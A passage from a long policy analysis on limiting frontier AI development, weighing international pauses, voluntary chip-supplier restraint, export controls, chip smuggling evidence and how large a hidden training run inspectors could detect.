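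Cooperation lasts much longer when monitoring is cheaper. It lasts until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but fails from the start if monitoring costs twice as much. At the original cost, it lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also do the same verified safety research. All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year US–China pause in Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

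Gan takes several inputs from that group's judgements and calls the calibration illustrative, so the direction of the results deserves more weight than the dates. A hardwired pause would also remove the model's main source of instability. If factories stopped making training-capable chips and owners retired the old ones, a cheater would have less training compute each year, although better methods could make up for the loss.

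### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Governments have agreed on supply controls before. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting the following year and published common guidelines in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments. They agree to export listed nuclear items only on certain conditions, including IAEA inspections in the receiving country.

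Each member puts the guidelines into its own export law, and a company that exports without the required licence can face prosecution at home. The guidelines are not a treaty, and the group has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. Members also tell one another when they refuse to license equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, and the others agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting the government that refused it. Under a similar rule for chips, Japan would consult the Netherlands before letting Nikon fill an order that the Dutch had refused to let ASML fill.

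Such a system can bind a supplier under the four-part test even though the supplier's government can still change its mind. For example, in 2008, under pressure from the United States, the group's members exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. China, a member since 2004, later built more reactors in Pakistan and maintained that an earlier deal covered them.

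The comparison suits Belfield's agreement better than the two pauses. The nuclear exporters wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and the most powerful of them already had it. A pause on AI would restrict the leaders themselves, which makes it more like an arms-control treaty. *Who Can Say No?* cites the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

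The nuclear group also relied on an existing treaty and inspectorate, and chips have neither. Its members license small numbers of specialised items, often for state-owned buyers, whereas companies buy AI chips by the million. A country can also train a model on another country's chips over the internet, but it cannot get plutonium from a foreign reactor that way.

One advantage of chips is that fewer companies can make the essential equipment. ASML needs mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, and shipping each of its EUV machines takes 20 lorries and three cargo planes. That supply chain would be hard to copy in secret. But much chip manufacturing takes place in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and most governments do not recognise as a state. China would be reluctant to sign an agreement with Taiwan as an equal member, and an agreement that left out TSMC's factories would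 accomplish little.

### Objections to a pause

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making AI safe will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, show China that it is serious and try hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

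ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs an agreement to slow down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American developers held back their releases, Chinese ones would have less to copy. This is a good argument for a modest domestic slowdown, but it is less relevant to a ten-year pause because even a follower that had to do all its own research would have time to catch up.

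Another objection concerns the power needed to enforce a pause. At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as protein-structure predictors. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, said that enforcing it would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Other opponents fear that a body able to enforce a worldwide ban could become a permanent tyranny.

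How much surveillance a pause needs depends on what it forbids. Monitoring chip factories and large data centres would directly affect few people. Hodak's warning applies more to the MIRI draft, because restricting research could lead governments to scan what ordinary users ask AI systems. A ban on research methods also has to cover what scientists write and discuss, which nobody can check by counting chips.

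Critics of a pause also argue that the danger is not great enough to justify one. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that three years after campaigners sought a pause on large AI experiments in 2023, humanity was still here and US unemployment was 4.3%. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Supporters could answer that they fear systems more capable than any available in 2023, but this means they have to ask for a costly agreement before they can point to the catastrophe it would prevent.

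A pause could increase the danger once it ended if developers had kept accumulating chips, because they could then use all of them at once to make very fast progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses for 12 months and then catches up, and adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe into a total hazard. A pause at the start adds 0.028 to that total during the wait but subtracts 0.201 afterwards, because the developer has learned more about safety. In the same scenario, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total, because the developer has a more dangerous model during the wait.

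Halting production of training-capable chips would reduce this stockpile, but governments would still need a plan for leaving the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests raising a compute cap in steps as members meet agreed conditions. A production halt would be less flexible because factories would need time to start making training-capable chips again. That delay would make a sudden race less likely, but it would also slow a country's response to cheating.

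Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that if no new frontier models were developed, the developers of the best existing ones could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but a pause is still a long way off. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. The channel could help prevent misunderstandings after an AI-driven cyberattack and might get officials used to sharing technical information, but it doesn't require either government to open a data centre to the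 other.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump said in September that the United States had to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China. In early December, Chinese researchers were resisting American calls for a slowdown and favoured targeted safeguards, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

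China has particular reasons to be suspicious of a pause. It would stop China while China was behind, and the United States would be proposing it while restricting China's access to chips. American negotiators could offer to relax export controls on inference-only chips, which would give Chinese companies more computing power to run existing models without helping them train new ones. The United States would then need to be sure that nobody could adapt those chips for training, and China would want proof that the United States could not switch them off.

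## Do voluntary limits last?

While the United States and China are only talking, any limit that goes beyond existing law depends on suppliers that can drop it. People who would leave limits to the suppliers expect them to last, because the companies deal with one another for years and value their reputations. Sceptics expect suppliers to drop the limits as soon as a large order comes in. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, where companies profit by jointly restricting supply, but each can profit more, for a while, by cheating.

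### Repeated dealing among suppliers

Suppose two chip suppliers both refuse to sell to a developer they consider dangerous. Each earns c in profit per quarter while both refuse. If one sells alone, it earns d that quarter. The other notices, and from the next quarter both sell and each earns p per quarter. A supplier values a dollar of next quarter's profit at δ dollars today, where δ is less than 1.

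Holding back for good is worth c/(1 − δ). Breaking ranks is worth d now and p in every later quarter, or d + δp/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

With c = 8, d = 12 and p = 5, δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. A company would fall below that only if it demanded a return of more than 75% per quarter, so restraint looks easy.

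Voluntary limits are harder to sustain if cheating takes longer to discover. If the second supplier needs a year to notice, the first earns d for four quarters, and δ must be at least 0.87. Such a delay is plausible when chips pass through assemblers and neoclouds before they reach a developer. The number of suppliers also matters. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) puts it first among the factors that affect whether companies can hold back without an explicit agreement.

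If each supplier expects the other to sell, each does better by selling too, no matter how much it values the future. The punishment for selling is also an odd one for a safety limit, because the second supplier punishes the first by also selling to the dangerous developer.

The larger problem is that the example assumes c is greater than p. That is normal in a cartel, because selling fewer chips raises the price of the rest. But refusing one developer may not raise prices much, and then both suppliers earn more when both sell. If c is only 4,

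(12 − 4)/(12 − 5) ≈ 1.14

and since δ cannot exceed 1, no amount of patience is enough. The suppliers need a reason from outside the market to hold back, such as a threat of regulation.

Suppose that in any quarter when both sell freely, there is a chance q that the government responds with a measure that costs each of them 4. Their expected profit from selling freely falls to 5 − 4q. For suppliers with a δ of 0.9, restraint can last only if

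0.9 ≥ 8/(7 + 4q)

so q must be at least 0.47. In this example, a fall in the chance of government action from 50% to 45% would be enough to end restraint, even though the government would still be quite likely to act.

### Restraint to forestall regulation

Other economic models estimate how much a company will give up to prevent a law. In a simple version, a law would cost a supplier $100 million a year and has a 60% chance of passing. If a voluntary limit would prevent the law, the supplier should be willing to accept a limit that costs up to $60 million a year. If the chance of the law passing falls to 10%, the supplier should accept a cost of no more than $10 million a year.

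Some models also include campaigners, who have to spend money to get a law passed. The company only needs to do enough to make the campaign no longer worth the money, so the voluntary limit is usually weaker than the law it prevents. When the threat of a law fades, the company in these models drops whatever is expensive to maintain. It may keep safeguards that it has already paid for and that are cheap to run.

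Some regulators use such threats deliberately. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that agencies in Japan and Europe can encourage companies to join a voluntary programme by threatening stricter rules. Mexico has instead offered companies a reward, a "clean" certificate that in effect let them delay inspections and possible fines.

A threat against a whole industry is weaker than one against a single company. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. If a careless sale by AMD led Congress to pass a strict law, Nvidia would have to obey it too. Nvidia's size reduces this problem, because a company with most of the market would bear most of the law's cost and might limit its sales even if AMD did not. Nvidia's 51%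 condition, which came when new federal rules seemed likely, is consistent with these models.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The best-studied voluntary programme of this kind is Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that the Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989 and required every member to adopt. The chemical industry's reputation had suffered after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Basta reported in the trade press that some people argued the industry was trying "to head off an avalanche of regulation". Nash studied such codes across several industries and found that trade associations adopted them only where the public and government distrusted the industry or thought it unsafe.

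The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for how much a company had to cut its pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust rules often restrict the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

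King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether the programme worked, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, and measured how fast members and non-members improved.

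Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main models they improved more slowly. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. More polluting companies were also more likely to be members.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Emissions fell faster after Responsible Care began, and non-members accounted for the acceleration. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

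A later study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found a worse result. It adjusted statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of decline.

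The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect, possibly because a company could pass an audit by having the required management practices even if it hadn't cut its pollution.

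Responsible Care has therefore lasted, in that companies stayed members, but there is no evidence that it made their plants cleaner. A limit on chip sales could last in the same way. Every supplier might keep a know-your-customer policy for twenty years, and have an auditor confirm that the policy existed, while chips still reached the developers it was meant to exclude.

### The White House commitments of 2023

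In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting safety results. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

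The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Nvidia scored 50% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores.

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half the companies had no models that generate either and passed automatically. Protecting model weights is more demanding, and 11 companies scored zero for it. The paper's opening summary gives an average of 17% for protecting weights. The results section gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right if 11 companies scored zero and none received full marks.

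These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about security is reasonable. They scored the companies only once and had no comparison group, so their results can't show whether compliance was fading or whether the promises had changed anything. The results do show that vague promises are hard to check from outside. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future ones specify what evidence would count as keeping them.

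### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is a clearer case of a company dropping a voluntary limit. In September 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced a promise to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The third version of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It described the political climate as "anti-regulatory". Some safeguards it would need for more capable models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a study in which the research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

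Competition was the central reason Anthropic gave in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for easing its safety restrictions. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

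Both sets of economic models would predict a change like this. Anthropic expected its rivals not to hold back, and it no longer expected regulation soon. The new policy resembles the strategy in the two-supplier example. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet done so. It also promises a delay if it is clearly in the lead, but only while it believes the lead is significant.

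Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not keep.

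Anthropic did keep the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025. It said it had achieved these at reasonable cost, which also fits the prediction that companies keep measures they have already paid for and drop expensive promises they have yet to fulfil. According to Anthropic, the policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026, after three revisions in about three months.

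This is one case, and it concerns a limit a developer set on itself. A chip supplier's limit might be easier to keep, because a supplier that refuses a customer gives up a sale, while a developer that pauses may fall behind other leading developers. But even Anthropic, which had built much of its reputation on caution, found its pledge too burdensome before it had to pause over any model.

### Scarce chips and unsold chips

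Suppliers could refuse customers unusually easily in 2026 because they could sell almost every chip to someone else. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its most advanced manufacturing was about three times its capacity, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). In April 2026 he did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold their output through 2026, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

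Suppose Nvidia would make $20,000 on a chip sold to a customer it distrusts, and $19,000 on the same chip sold to the next buyer in the queue. Refusing the first customer costs it $1,000. If there is a glut and no other buyer is waiting, refusing costs it the full $20,000.

The repeated-dealing condition gives a similar result. With c still at 8 and p at 5, d might be only 8.5 for a supplier with no spare chips, which gains little by abandoning the limit, and 20 for a supplier with a full warehouse.

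| Supply of chips | Profit from breaking ranks (d) | Lowest δ at which restraint can last |
|---|---|---|
| Sold out | 8.5 | 0.14 |
| Original example | 12 | 0.57 |
| Large unsold stock | 20 | 0.80 |

A glut could also lower p, because suppliers that sell freely would undercut one another. If p fell to 2, the last figure would be 0.67, and restraint would still be harder than in the original example.

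Nvidia's H200 chips have been both unsold and scarce. In late 2025 the company had about 700,000 of them in stock because customers had moved on to its newer Blackwell chips. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 together fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to IFP. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, the H200s in stock were worth about $19 billion. After President Trump announced in December that he would allow H200 sales to China, Chinese companies ordered more than two million, and Nvidia restarted production to fill the orders.

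By early March, Nvidia had made about 250,000 more chips but was still waiting for Beijing to approve the imports. It then moved its manufacturing capacity at TSMC to the newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. "Nvidia has to move on to what it can achieve with certainty", a person familiar with the decision said, according to CNAS. Giving up production for China cost Nvidia little while it could use the same capacity for other customers. About two weeks later, after Beijing gave its approval, Huang said that production for China would restart.

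Nvidia couldn't turn finished H200s into Vera Rubin chips, so it had a stronger reason to find a buyer for its stock, and it looked for one in the market where limits were most controversial. This is some evidence that companies won't restrain sales when they have excess chips, but it isn't conclusive. The US government had approved the sales, so Nvidia could reasonably think it had no public duty to refuse them. The H200 was also still in demand, as its median rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later.

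A chip glut is possible. After the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, manufacturers built factories to meet that demand, and many were left with capacity they could not use. Similar cycles have reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. Factories take years to build, so those begun during the AI boom could open after demand has slowed. Opinions differ on when the shortage will end. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

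### Cases in which restraint held

The best counter-example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a group formed by American nuclear operators that inspects its members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and they competed less with one another because the government regulated the industry. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

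Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that the programme improved its members' accident record. It put the cost of accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents, because an explosion destroys their plant and may kill their workers, while people outside the company bear most of the harm from its emissions. The DNA-synthesis companies that have screened orders since 2009 also have a strong interest in screening, because a company that sold someone the materials to start an epidemic might not survive the scandal.

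In each of these cases, a company that relaxed its standards risked a serious loss, either from an accident or from a regulator. Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, similarly finds in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. He adds that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance. The later finding on certification suggests that outside checks may do little without that pressure.

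Chip suppliers have less to fear from a bad sale, because they would bear only part of any harm it caused. That harm might come years later, and investigators might struggle to show which supplier's chips had made it possible. A scandal can still hurt a supplier quickly, as the Megaspeed scandal did, but that was largely because prosecutors and the Commerce Department were involved.

### What would settle the question

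To test whether a voluntary limit lasts, researchers would need to observe one when the supplier has unsold chips, no law is expected, and the refused sale would be legal. Since November 2026, many large rentals to Chinese customers have required a licence, so refusing them no longer shows much about voluntary restraint. A better case would be refusing to supply an American developer that rejects a safety audit, because no export rule stops Nvidia or AMD from supplying it.

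Suppose Nvidia published a rule against selling to such developers and AMD did not. Researchers could follow both companies' sales, including those through assemblers and neoclouds, from the shortage into a glut. If Nvidia kept refusing for a year while its unsold chips piled up and AMD took the orders, that would be considerable evidence that voluntary limits can last. If Nvidia made exceptions as soon as its warehouses filled, the case for relying on such limits would be very weak. One company might hold out because of an unusual chief executive, so the result would be more convincing if several suppliers behaved the same way.

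Nobody can currently run this test on Nvidia's 51% condition. Nvidia never wrote the limit down, so it could lapse and no one outside the company could prove it.

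## Do binding limits last?

Unlike Nvidia's 51% condition, a published regulation can't lapse unnoticed, but it can stop working. Smugglers may evade it, buyers may switch to chips it doesn't cover, better training methods may make its threshold too high, and the government that wrote it may withdraw it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on these problems.

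### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The lower end is the best supported, because indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. The upper end depends on the amount of undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025) had earlier extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

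Customs records also point to smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling, but rarely by a factor of six.

The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026 and charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of those servers went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 10,000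 chips. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the buyer, an alleged front company, provided 5% of Supermicro's revenue in those two years.

Most of these allegations are still unproven. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, admitted four counts in October, while Liaw has pleaded not guilty and the third man has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. If the allegations are true, the group deceived the compliance staff of a large American supplier, and a binding control failed there for at least a year. Prosecutors charged the men only after the servers had reached China.

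### The price gap

Chinese prices give a rough measure of how hard it is to smuggle chips. The table shows what a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has cost. The first two rows come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, the third from TechRadar's earlier report, and the last from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

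| Date | Price in China | Price elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| October 2026 | About $2.8 million | About $600,000 | 4.7 |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | About $600,000 | 5 to 6 |

The ratios are approximate because sellers offer different configurations. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, gives an American price of only about $400,000.

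The Standard's sources say prices rose sharply after the Supermicro charges, which suggests that enforcement cut supply. But demand was also growing, and nobody has separated its effect on prices from that of enforcement. The Standard cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of the text AI systems process worldwide rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026.

A high price also makes smuggling more profitable for anyone still willing to do it. In late 2025, a smuggler who lost one server in eight would only have broken even on the hardware. At a price of $3.4 million, a smuggler could lose four in five and still break even. Enforcement therefore has to keep getting tougher, or the profits will attract new smugglers. Ferreira reports that buyers in Shenzhen could still find B300 servers by asking the right person.

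### Chips designed to stay under the threshold

Nvidia adapted to the controls legally. The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. According to Epoch AI, China accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in this period. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, which brought both chips under the controls, but by then they had been on sale for about a year. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

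In February 2024 Nvidia introduced the H20, with much less computing power:

TPP = 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368

The revised BIS rule began to cover chips of this kind at a TPP of 2,400, which measures calculation speed but not memory speed. Nvidia's H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but Nvidia gave it fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, 14 months after the chip appeared.

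Nvidia did not evade the rules by designing chips just below the threshold. If regulators choose a threshold well, they should be content for such chips to be sold. But Nvidia could redesign a chip within months, while BIS took about a year to respond each time.

### Chinese substitutes

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By April 2026 it had 55% and AMD 4%, according to The Standard. Huawei and other Chinese designers were taking much of the rest.

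Huawei reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 of its Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025. The 910C, the better of the two, is rated at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly four-fifths of an H100's speed. Even if all 400,000 had been 910Cs, they would have matched the computing power of only about 315,000 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025. Epoch AI adds that the chips tend to have many defects and that Huawei's output is spread among several developers, which both make a very large training run harder.

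SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a higher estimate of China's capacity. It puts the output of advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) at the Chinese foundry SMIC at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of them for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year, but it has other customers. High-bandwidth memory, which each processor needs to become a finished AI chip, is probably a tighter limit than wafers. China has struggled to make this memory, and US rules have restricted it since December 2024.

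Raw speed may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that large Chinese companies were scrambling for Huawei chips after a new AI model suggested the chips could perform very well. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for less efficient chips by using more of them, because it has enough cheap energy.

Export controls probably sped up competition from Chinese chips, as opponents of the controls argue, but China has also pushed its companies towards domestic chips when American ones were legally available. Lifting a control does not necessarily win back customers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese chips as already taking over the market by the time Beijing let in the first Nvidia H200s.

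### Better training methods and a fixed limit

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If a model needs C(0) operations today, an equally capable one will need

C(t) = C(0) ÷ 3^t

after t years. Since 3^3 is 27, the law will permit after three years what would now take 27 times the limit, or 2.7 × 10^27 operations. To keep the original capability out of reach, officials would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10^24.

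Threefold a year is near the middle of published estimates, but the range is wide. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: five to 14 months). Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

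| Rate of improvement | Fall in compute needed per year | Growth in what a fixed limit permits after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 64 times |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times |

A legislator setting a three-year limit would therefore not know whether it would loosen by a factor of six or nearly 150. Some evidence suggests that small developers gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the most important improvements helped large models much more than small ones.

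Limits on training compute also weaken when developers improve a model after its initial training. A developer might spend 6 × 10^25 operations on the initial run and the same again on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its scores. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 breaks the law only if officials add the two together. Some proposals address this explicitly, such as the MIRI draft, which sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for later training.

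Letting a finished model work longer on each problem is harder to cover. With 100 billion weights and two operations per weight, a model that writes a million pieces of text while solving a problem uses

10^6 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^17 operations

A developer could run long attempts at 500 million problems before using as much compute as one training run at the limit, and a law on training wouldn't count any of that compute. A limit on chips holds up better, because a developer with fewer chips can also run fewer long attempts.

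### What size of violation inspectors could detect

As training methods improve, a violation also needs fewer chips and so becomes easier to hide. The next table shows how many H100s would be needed to match the capability of today's 10^26-operation run in 90 days, if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed |
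|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 130 |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) study which controls would still work on violations of these sizes. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping registered data centres from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to registered data centres, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They think the size of the violation matters little for the first two, since inspectors can monitor every registered chip and only a few factories make new ones, but hidden chips get much harder to find as sites shrink.

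Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

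| Control | Smallest violation it could detect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A site with about 10,000 H100s | Deliberately concealed sites, possibly as large as 100,000 |
| Electricity records | Also about 10,000 H100s | Needs the power company's cooperation |
| Ownership and sales records | Missing chips rather than a particular site | On the order of a million chips may have no traceable owner |
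| Tracking chips from the factory | No minimum size in principle | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Monitoring inside registered sites | No minimum size in principle | Chips at unregistered sites |

The 10,000 figure is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out political and legal obstacles, such as a government that refuses to admit inspectors.

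Even so, the figure is a useful check on proposed thresholds. The four international proposals they compare would prohibit training runs starting at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A 90-day run at the upper end would need about 320,000 H100s, which would be difficult to conceal, while one at the lower end would need about 320. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies from 758 H100s, so BIS has to rely on customer records and informants to find most violations. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case would be roughly at the limit of what a satellite could find if they were all in one building.

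### Washington's reversals on the H20 and H200

The US government has also loosened its own controls. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped the trade. By July it was promising to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for the licences. The Chinese government then urged Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

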